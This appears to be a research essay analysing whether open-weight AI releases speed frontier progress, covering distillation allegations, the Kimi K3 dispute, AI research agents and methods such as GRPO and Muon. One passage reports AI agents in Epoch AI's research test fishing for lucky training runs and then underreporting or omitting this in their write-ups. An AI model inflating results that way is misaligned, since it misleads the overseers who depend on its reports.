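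The gap in points does differ, because it equals the lag multiplied by the frontier's speed. But this only helps an observer who already knows what the gap would have been without releases. From a five-point gap we can infer that the frontier is moving at 15 points a year, which we could have measured directly, but we can't tell why it is moving at that speed.

A changing lag is no better as evidence about the frontier. If both kinds of model improve at a steady pace, the lag changes each month by

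1 − (open speed ÷ closed speed)

months. Followers gaining 15 points a year on a leader gaining 10 reduce the lag by half a month every month. Followers gaining 9 points a year on a leader gaining 6 reduce it by exactly as much. A shrinking lag therefore shows that followers are improving faster than the leader did at the same level, and it looks the same whether the leader is speeding up or slowing down.

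Something close to the constant-lag case happened in 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), or about 2.2 points a month since April. The lag Raschka measured on a different index hardly changed, with the best open model 95 days behind when Kimi K3 came out in July and 93 days behind on 3 December.

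Frontier progress roughly doubled in speed during a year of strong open releases. The releases may have contributed to this, but closed labs could equally have sped up for their own reasons while open developers kept pace. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

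### What the three views predict

| View | Frontier, compared with a world without releases | Lag | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases speed the frontier | Faster | Shorter if followers benefit most, longer if the leader does | Leaders use methods they lacked before a release, or bring their own plans forward after it |
| Releases mainly spread what exists | The same | Any length, provided open models stay behind | Use of AI grows while leaders' methods and plans stay the same |
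| Releases slow the frontier | Slower | Short enough to take the leader's customers | Leaders earn less from each model and then spend less on the next |

A lag measurement could refute only the diffusion view's prediction that open models stay behind. To do so, it would have to include the models that closed labs haven't released.

The argument that releases slow the frontier holds only if the lag is short compared with the time a developer takes to earn back its costs. At the present pace, customers wouldn't leave the leader for a model nine months out of date. So the private-test estimates, if they reflect what customers notice, weaken Ball's argument, and the public-test estimates fit it better. Even a short lag doesn't show that leaders have cut their spending, though. In the 2026 figures above, the frontier sped up with open models about three months behind, but Ball could reply that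 it would have sped up even more without them.

There is some evidence that the frontier can move fast even when open models aren't close behind. On Epoch AI's furniture test, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open models about seven months behind. The April jump in hacking ability also came from closed labs, when open models trailed by several months. Open models probably weren't the source of those abilities. They may still have contributed general methods or put pressure on the labs, but scores on these tests wouldn't show either effect.

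The closest competitor to a leading lab is usually another closed lab. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. In Armstrong's model, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the runner-up. That margin was already zero, so the open follower would matter little in the model. Open releases could still matter by adding teams to the race or keeping a weaker closed lab in it.

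A better test would look for a break in the supply of open models. Suppose the main open-weight developers kept their models closed for a year. If the frontier slowed some months later while computing power kept growing as before, that would support the view that releases had been speeding it up. A faster frontier and heavier investment would support Ball's view, and no change would support the diffusion view. The developers would have to stop for their own reasons, because a ban prompted by fear of a rival country might come with a burst of government spending that changed the result.

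Without such a break, the useful evidence is in the last column of the table, and most of it requires dates. To show that a leader learned a method from an open release, we need evidence that it started using the method after the release and wasn't about to find it anyway.

Release dates can mislead too. Cloutier and colleagues find that since late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new frontier model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the early scaling era. If releases are evenly spaced, the next closed model will arrive an average of about 25 days after an open release on a random date. A lab that releases so often must have had that model nearly finished already, so the short gap doesn't show that it was responding to the open release.

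### When followers copy

Copying would produce a constant lag. Suppose an open developer can do only what closed models could do four months earlier. When the frontier speeds up, the open developer speeds up four months later, so the lag stays the same. In this case, all the influence runs from the closed labs to the open developer.

A pause at the frontier would distinguish a follower that only copies from one that improves through its own research, even if their lag had been the same until then. Suppose the leader in the example stops improving in January at 80 points, with an open follower at 76.7. If the follower only copies, it reaches 80 in May and stays there, because there is nothing left to copy. If it has been gaining 10 points a year through its own research, it also reaches 80 in May but is at 81.7 by July.

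The years 2023 and 2024 came fairly close to such a pause. Cloutier and colleagues say the frontier didn't rise much beyond GPT-4 in that period, mostly because OpenAI worked on making it cheaper and faster. Open models steadily caught up, and DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o in December 2024. But OpenAI had released o1-preview three months earlier, so the frontier had already advanced. A closed lab took the next big step, as one would expect if followers mostly copied, but the pause was too short to show whether followers could have taken that step themselves.

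Cloutier and colleagues see the same cycle in each era. A closed lab pulls ahead with an advance, then other developers work out how it was done, reproduce it and catch up. Copying here includes both training on a closed model's outputs and independent work that starts from the knowledge that something is possible. Such independent work takes real research skill, and developers who have it may also find improvements of their own.

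Even a pure copy can take customers from the leader or alarm a government, but the leader can't learn anything from it. Few real followers are pure copies, though. Kimi K3, for example, included original architectural ideas. A developer that copies nine abilities out of ten and invents one useful method can show the same four-month lag as one that copies everything, and the leader may still want that method.

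## What other developers gain from the weights

Developers usually copy a model's abilities through distillation, in which a stronger "teacher" model produces training data for a weaker "student" model. The teacher can be a closed model accessed through a paid service or an open one running on the developer's own machines. With open weights, a developer can also skip distillation and start training from the teacher's weights.

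### How distillation works

The developer collects prompts, such as programming problems, and has the teacher answer them. It usually discards bad answers, for example code that doesn't run. It then trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token (roughly a word) at a time.

At every point in a text, a language model gives each word it knows a probability of coming next. Suppose the text so far is "The soup is too" and only three words can follow. The teacher gives "hot" a probability of 0.6, "salty" 0.3 and "cold" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the teacher happened to write "hot", and the developer can see only that word, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

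−ln q(hot),

where q is the student's probability. The loss starts at 0.69 and would be zero if the student were certain of "hot".

A developer that can see all the teacher's probabilities, written p, can instead reduce

−Σ p(w) ln q(w),

where the sum runs over every word w. This starts at 1.20 in the example. It can't fall below 0.90, the value it reaches when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

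The last two columns below show how hard one training step pushes each word up or down.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Push if only "hot" is visible | Push if all probabilities are visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| salty | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Training the student on only "hot" makes it less likely to write "salty", even though the teacher gives "salty" three times the probability the student does. Over many answers, the teacher would sometimes write "salty" or "cold", and the changes to the student's probabilities would average out to the last column. Training on the teacher's full probabilities provides that average immediately.

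A teacher model can also grade a student model's attempts or write tasks for it to practise on. A student that only imitates its teacher tends to stay at or below the teacher's level, but practice on tasks with checkable answers can take it further, because it can find solutions that the teacher wouldn't have.

### What a download offers that a paid service doesn't

A paid service usually returns only the text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely words. A customer could estimate the rest by sending the same prompt repeatedly. About 100 repeats would typically put "salty" within five percentage points of its true 30%, but a long answer has thousands of points, each needing its own repeats. Anyone with the weights can get the exact probabilities in a single pass. Training another model to match them is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. Otherwise, the probabilities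 need some conversion.

Developers who download the weights also face no usage cap and can see all of the model's written reasoning, which closed labs often hide because it makes good training material.

The right to modify the weights probably saves developers the most money. A developer who trains a model on a closed model's outputs still needs weights to start from, and somebody has to pay for the initial training that produces them. DeepSeek's R1 report describes how the company trained six smaller open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, which also has open weights.

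### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

The best-documented allegations concern open-weight developers learning from closed models. OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was distilling leading American models to train R1's successor, using new methods to evade OpenAI's defences.

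In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was allegedly after |
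|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use by AI agents |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |

Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer and to grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

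None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Mahmood noted in written testimony to the House committee that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through payment methods, IP addresses and, in some cases, details that matched named researchers. This makes it fairly believable that the exchanges happened, but Anthropic published no estimate of how much they improved any model. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the improvement, since MiniMax had almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges are about four times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its six small models, so they could have made a real difference to post-training, though they would have been a tiny part of a large model's total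 training data.

Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because it supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are. If Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, as Anthropic says, the open developers involved would find it hard to overtake the labs they copy.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

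On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) quotes him calling large-scale, covert distillation unacceptable. But he also praised "legitimate" distillation for producing smaller, more efficient models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

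China's Commerce Ministry answered that the accusations lacked any actual evidence. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none of them.

By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot unveiled K3, which limits what Moonshot could have copied from it. Five weeks is too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch on Fable's answers, but Moonshot could have added some of them during post-training. MiniMax changed its target within a day, which suggests that five weeks is enough for this. Moonshot could also have been learning from older Claude models for much longer.

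Science and Technology Daily's *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026) defends Moonshot by pointing to the original architecture in K3's technical report. That architecture shows that Moonshot does serious research, but it doesn't show where the training examples came from, because a company can design a new kind of model and then train it partly on Claude's answers.

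The public evidence against Moonshot isn't conclusive either. Ji and Pedone note in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that the earlier Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, but a model could pick that up from the many Claude conversations people have posted online. A commenter quoted on thezvi said K3 seemed oddly weak at hacking for a model so good at programming. Fable refuses many hacking tasks, so a model trained on its outputs would have had few examples to learn from. But Moonshot could also have left such material out of training, or K3 could be worse at complicated reasoning.

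Mowshowitz concludes that distillation from Claude accounts for part of K3, but nowhere near all of it. Dean Ball likewise wrote that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance, although his employer, OpenAI, would benefit if it did. Lambert thought the contribution relatively small. A partial contribution seems most likely, which would mean that K3 combined some abilities the closed labs already had with some of Moonshot's own work.

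Publishing K3's weights then made both parts available to everyone. If Moonshot did train on Claude's answers, other developers can now learn from Claude indirectly through K3, without an Anthropic account and with access to K3's full output probabilities.

### American products built on Kimi

American companies have also gained some capability from Chinese open models. Gordon (2026) reports three examples in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, used Kimi to help build its programming model, Composer 2. Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, used Kimi K2.5 to produce early post-training data for its model Inkling. The delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6.

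Only the first two are relevant to AI development. Thinking Machines used Kimi as a teacher, and Cursor used it in building a product that competes with the closed labs' products. An open model is especially valuable to a company like Cursor, which knows what its users want but would otherwise have to pay for an entire large training run. It can instead spend that money on the work it knows best.

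These companies aren't known to have advanced the frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google aren't publicly known to have used an open model as the teacher for a flagship either. The Chinese ministry's claim would say more about the speed of frontier progress if the ministry had named one of those three. A leading lab normally has a better teacher in-house, and can use that model's full output probabilities as freely as anyone can use K3's.

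A leading lab might still learn from an open model in a field where the open model is better. thezvi reports that K3 ranked first on a public comparison of web page designs, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A lab that wanted to improve its own model's designs could train it on thousands of examples from K3. That would advance the frontier in web design, though probably not in much else.

### When catching up becomes getting ahead

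A follower that downloads an open model starts some distance behind and has to cover that distance while the leader keeps moving. If the model is L months behind and the follower wants to draw level within m months, it must improve

1 + L/m

times as fast as the leader. From four months behind, roughly the recent average on Epoch AI's index, drawing level in three months requires 2.3 times the leader's pace. Doing it in a year requires 1.3 times.

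Kimi K3.1 Pro gives an idea of how much a developer can gain by training released weights further. In the 100 days between the two releases of weights, further training of K3 cut Moonshot's lag behind the leader from 95 days to 64. Moonshot made 131 days of frontier progress in those 100 days, or 1.3 times the leader's pace. It would have needed almost twice the leader's pace to catch up in that time. Most companies starting from the same weights would presumably have made less progress because they lacked Moonshot's practice tasks.

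K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, which shows that catching up and getting ahead differ little when several labs are close together. But the formula assumes that a follower can keep the same pace throughout, and a follower near the frontier runs out of things to copy. Mowshowitz expects the change from following to leading to be huge, difficult and expensive for the Chinese labs, and to take a while even if American companies stopped.

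Open weights help a trailing developer advance the frontier only if it also has its own research ability and enough compute to do the research. Otherwise, downloading them just helps it reach the leader's old position for less money. A trailing developer could also find a valuable method well before it catches up, but the leader would then gain from the method and wouldn't need that developer's weights.

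### Can AI models invent training methods?

Open models could do some of the research themselves, so a follower would need less research ability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to measure how well the best closed models do this. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method. It gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. It judged the results against a method humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper describing that method.

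Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A developer that relied on such an agent would have to check everything it reported, which would use up some of the expert time the agent was supposed to save.

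The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were probably trained on descriptions of the human method, but neither matched it. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several experiments went badly. Having the right idea evidently wasn't enough, so another developer with a published paper and a capable agent could still fail to reproduce the result.

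### How open models do as researchers

Epoch AI's test included no open models, but Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compares open and closed ones on an easier kind of research. Prime Intellect, a startup that supports open AI development, had 18 models try to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Each agent had eight Nvidia H200 chips and no internet access. The longest runs lasted more than a week.

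| Model | Access | Steps in its best run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 3,150 | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 3,205 | 12.3% |

Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 5 and better than Sol, while its predecessor Kimi K2.7 closed only 7.2% of the gap. The ranking is rough because two runs of the same model typically finished 54 steps apart after a day, and the best runs lasted different lengths of time. K3 also got its best result with Prime Intellect's own agent software, and with Moonshot's software it closed 45.8% of the gap. Even so, an open model was clearly among the better research agents of summer 2026.

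The models mostly found similar ideas but differed in how well they tested them. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run, or attributed a crash in their own code to the idea. K3 reviewed its recipe and removed two earlier improvements that a later change had made useless. It also perfected one step of the calculation in a small simulation, tried it in real training, and dropped it when the results got slightly worse. This is ordinary, competent research practice, and it is useful to a developer that doesn't have enough staff to test all its ideas.

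None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, though. This probably explains why Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap here but achieved only 2% in Epoch AI's test. Tuning a small model gives quick, exact feedback on each change, so patience and careful measurement can produce large gains, while Epoch AI's task required a new idea. Prime Intellect also doubts that improvements found on such a small model would necessarily work on large ones.

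Public evidence doesn't yet show that outsiders with AI agents are speeding up this kind of work. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked records on seven optimisation problems, including the training of small language models and image classifiers. AI had contributed to the records in those two areas, but METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven. METR published the paper in mid-August, less than three weeks after Moonshot released K3's weights, so the results couldn't have captured much of K3's effect.

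### Who gains most from a free research agent

An agent needs chips to run its experiments. OpenRSI, a project that turns real model-development work into tests for AI agents, lists sample tasks that each take about 5,800 to 20,900 hours per run on one Nvidia H100 chip. If the work divides evenly, a lab with 10,000 of these chips can finish the largest task in about two hours, while a university with 64 would need nearly two weeks. Free weights give both the same agent, but the lab can test far more ideas.

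Suppose a research project takes ten days of human work and, at a well-equipped lab, ten days of experiments. A free AI agent does the human work in one day.

| Developer | Project before | Project with the free agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many chips, no good agent | 20 days | 11 days | 1.8 times |
| A tenth as many chips, no good agent | 110 days | 101 days | 1.1 times |
| Many chips, already has an agent as good | 11 days | 11 days | None |

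The last row describes the leader, which would gain little from an agent weaker than the one it uses. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's researchers already use Sol throughout development, from fixing training systems to running experiments.

A developer gains most from open weights if it has plenty of chips but can't use the best closed agents. Because Anthropic won't sell to it, a large Chinese technology company fits this description better than a university or an American startup. An American company with many chips can usually pay for a better agent than any it could download.

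The same arithmetic limits how often a release could reach Greenblatt's suggested threshold of making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. If an agent did all the human work instantly but left the experiments unchanged, it could speed up research that much only where human work took at least a third of the total time. A good agent might also save compute by choosing better experiments, which is where the strongest models in Prime Intellect's test stood out.

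In principle, a follower could gain enough to catch up with the leader. If it had been four months behind and moving at the same pace, becoming 1.8 times as fast would close the gap in five months, provided the leader didn't speed up too. But METR's work at Anthropic suggests that leaders are speeding up, largely with the help of their own AI. The agents tested so far have also mostly recombined known methods, so a follower that depended on one would probably slow down as it approached the frontier.

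## Whether closed labs use methods published with open models

Even a lab that gains nothing from a rival's weights can copy the methods behind them. Greenblatt tolerated open releases except those that reveal important new methods. Three methods that spread with Chinese open models are good test cases: GRPO, a cheaper kind of reinforcement learning; a way of compressing a model's working memory; and Muon, a training rule.

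### GRPO

Reinforcement learning works better when each result is compared with what is expected for that task, since a right answer to a hard question should change the model more than a right answer to an easy one. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017, a second model called a critic provides this expectation by learning to predict how well the first model will do. The critic is typically as large as the first model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so it uses a lot of memory.

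DeepSeek got rid of the critic in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a February 2024 paper about an open mathematics model. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. The training signal for each answer is

(score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the signals are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the two right answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. Like PPO, GRPO limits how far one update can move the model. If the limit is 20%, making a right answer more than 20% likelier in one update does not improve the training objective any further.

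| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

Training reinforces a right answer more strongly when it is the only one of the four than when two are right. If all four are right, the model learns nothing from the question and the computing is wasted.

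Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), says that PPO keeps three copies of the model in memory (the model in training, a fixed reference copy and the critic), while GRPO keeps only the first two. But *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that stable training with GRPO typically takes 64 or more answers per question, so GRPO saves memory but uses more computing to generate answers. That trade-off probably matters less to a leading lab, which has the hardware to run the critic.

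### Latent attention and Muon

A language model stores numbers for every token it has read so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. In long texts, these stored numbers, called the key-value cache, can fill a chip's memory and limit how many customers the chip can serve. In May 2024, DeepSeek's V2 model introduced multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the cache by storing a compressed version of each token's numbers and reconstructing what the model needs. In DeepSeek-V3, each layer stores 576 numbers per token instead of the 32,768 that ordinary attention would need with the same number of heads (the parts of a layer that relate each token to earlier ones). Moonshot used the same technique in Kimi K2.

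Muon is an optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW, the standard optimizer for years, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats a layer's weights as one grid and evens out the update so that a few dominant patterns don't outweigh the rest. In tests reported in *Muon* (2025), it reached the same prediction error as AdamW with 48 to 52% of the computation.

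That saving doesn't always hold under measures other than the one the laboratory prefers. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW on small models and found that Muon did better every time when both had the same amount of data. But on language models, AdamW did better after the same amount of training time, because the standard version of Muon spent over half that time on its own calculations. That share should be much lower in large training runs, since each update covers far more text.

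Chinese developers of open models use one another's methods. Moonshot did a lot to show that Muon, which it didn't invent, works on large models. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how Liu and colleagues, including Moonshot researchers, adapted Muon by gradually shrinking the weights during training and adjusting the size of each update. They then released Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model trained this way, along with copies saved partway through training. For Kimi K2, Moonshot added MuonClip, a safeguard against unstable training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Z.AI then used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for V4.

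### What closed labs have disclosed

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use methods published with open models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture and training method, citing competition and safety, and closed labs have revealed little about their best models since.

OpenAI did have to reveal the architecture of gpt-oss. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes grouped-query attention, a method Google researchers published in 2023. Groups of attention heads share stored keys and values, with eight sets for 64 heads, which cuts the memory needed for them to an eighth of the usual amount. Half the layers also look back only 128 tokens. OpenAI used these methods to save memory instead of DeepSeek's latent attention, which had been public for 15 months. This is evidence against adoption, though only for one product.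 OpenAI may have picked a familiar design so that outsiders could run the model easily, and could be using something else in its closed models. It didn't name the optimizer or the reinforcement learning algorithm, so gpt-oss provides no evidence about whether OpenAI uses Muon or GRPO.

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, wrote on X that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. This is consistent with the dates, because OpenAI had released o1-preview four months before R1. But DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1-preview, so OpenAI could still have borrowed details from DeepSeek even if each lab found the core ideas on its own.

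Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed DeepSeek in an essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He found V3 more innovative than R1 and singled out its handling of the key-value cache and its use of mixture of experts. He also argued that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the steady fall in the cost of AI. The essay shows that Amodei saw something new in DeepSeek's methods, but not that Anthropic used any of them. Both men had commercial reasons to present DeepSeek as catching up rather than as a source of ideas.

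A lab can also learn about a method by hiring its inventor. Jordan, who invented Muon, went to work at OpenAI, so the company didn't need to learn about it from Moonshot, though Moonshot's results on large models may still have been useful.

There is no public confirmation that any leading closed model uses GRPO, latent attention or Muon. We can't infer much from this, because a lab would have the same reasons to keep quiet whether or not it had adopted these methods.

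### What the weights add to a paper

A method may work in small experiments but fail in large ones, or the reverse. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab that tested it only on small models might drop it. Releasing a large model's weights lets anyone test the model, and so see whether its methods work at scale. Rivals could also test it through a paid service, if they believed the developer's account of how it was trained.

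Evidence of this kind influences other developers. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a Portuguese-language project, cited reports of Muon's use in large models as a reason to try it. The team ran a pilot on about 25 billion tokens, found that training was much steadier than with AdamW alone, and used Muon for the full run. A leading lab could run a far bigger pilot, so it depends less on others' results. Moonshot's success could still help it decide which of many published ideas to test first.

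Open weights help outsiders most with latent attention, because the architecture is part of the finished model and the release gives them a working example. GRPO and Muon are training methods, which other developers learned about from papers and code. They could have done so even if DeepSeek and Moonshot had kept their weights private.

A published model design can also help people who build hardware. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) studies better ways of connecting AI chips. It uses a realistic but hypothetical model of about five trillion parameters, made by scaling up the published design of gpt-oss. If a closed lab later uses the paper's networking method, the gpt-oss release will have helped that lab through research unrelated to training a rival model.

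### From Llama to gpt-oss

OpenAI has used outside research on open models in at least one documented case. Many language models represent word order by rotating pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on a token's position. Some pairs rotate more slowly than others. If a model was trained only on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, its slow pairs have never rotated far, and it makes errors when a longer text rotates them further.

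In 2023, Bowen Peng and three colleagues, most of them from outside the large companies, published a fix called YaRN. It leaves the fast pairs alone and slows the slow ones, so that a long text stays within the range of angles the model was trained on. They tested YaRN by retraining Meta's Llama 2, which they could do only because Meta had released the weights, since a paid service wouldn't have let them change how the model handles position.

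An open release made the research behind YaRN possible. Alibaba was using the method by July 2024, according to its *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). A year later OpenAI, a mostly closed lab, used it to extend gpt-oss to 131,072 tokens and cited the YaRN paper.

YaRN, a method for extending the amount of text a model can read at once, probably didn't make much difference to the speed of frontier progress. Anthropic was selling a version of Claude that could read 100,000 tokens in May 2023, before YaRN came out, so at least one closed lab already had a way to handle long inputs. OpenAI used YaRN in an open-weight model but hasn't said whether its best models use it.

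The origin of another gpt-oss feature is less certain. Researchers studying open models, including Llama 2, found that the models direct a surprising amount of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. These "attention sinks" seem to absorb an attention head's excess attention when nothing in the text is relevant. Each head in gpt-oss instead has a learned number that lets it attend to nothing. In the model card, OpenAI describes this as similar to attention sinks and cites the research, but that doesn't establish where the idea came from.

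*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) has since examined the released gpt-oss weights and found that attention sinks appeared and disappeared from layer to layer, perhaps because only every other layer can attend to the start of a long text. Academic work like this could lead to better designs, but that takes time.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

If open releases were an important source of methods for closed labs, they might help explain why those labs have sped up. The most detailed evidence of the speed-up comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's scores on its version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and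 a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

METR credits AI's help with research for about 80% of the acceleration. The rest includes the effects of better management, new staff and anything Anthropic learned from open models, so on this estimate open releases could account for at most about a fifth of the acceleration.

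That limits how much open releases could have changed the speed of progress, but their total contribution could be larger. If published methods had always supplied a quarter of Anthropic's progress, most of their contribution would already have been part of the old pace and wouldn't count as acceleration. AI agents might also make published methods more valuable. An agent that reads each new paper and tests its ideas overnight would help Anthropic use other people's work sooner, and METR could reasonably attribute that gain to AI.

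The 80% is itself a guess, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it is too high. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

To double its pace, a lab would need 3.5 times as much labour if it added only labour, or twice as much of both labour and compute. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that counting this compute brings AI's share below half. Even with his correction, open releases could account for little more than before, because he reassigns most of what he subtracts from AI's share to compute.

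Anthropic's later speed-up may instead have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. In a comment on METR's report, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began this kind of training, while Anthropic's didn't. If Anthropic later sped up for the same reason, DeepSeek could have helped, since its R1 paper explained in January 2025 how to train a reasoning model. But Anthropic released its own reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only five weeks after R1, so it must already have had most of a working method.

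Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration at the frontier to April 2024, nine months before R1, so R1 didn't start the wider trend. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, but two months would be very little time for another lab to adopt the method, train a new model with it and release the result.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of how well the company's models predict text before post-training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the loss −ln q from the distillation example averaged over a text, so lower is better.

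Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The probability that the models typically assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

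The slow period makes it less likely that OpenAI quickly turned published methods into better base models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During that time, DeepSeek published latent attention and Moonshot showed that Muon worked on large models. OpenAI may have ignored both, or it may have used the savings to make its models cheaper instead of better. This record wouldn't show that, or the use of post-training methods such as GRPO.

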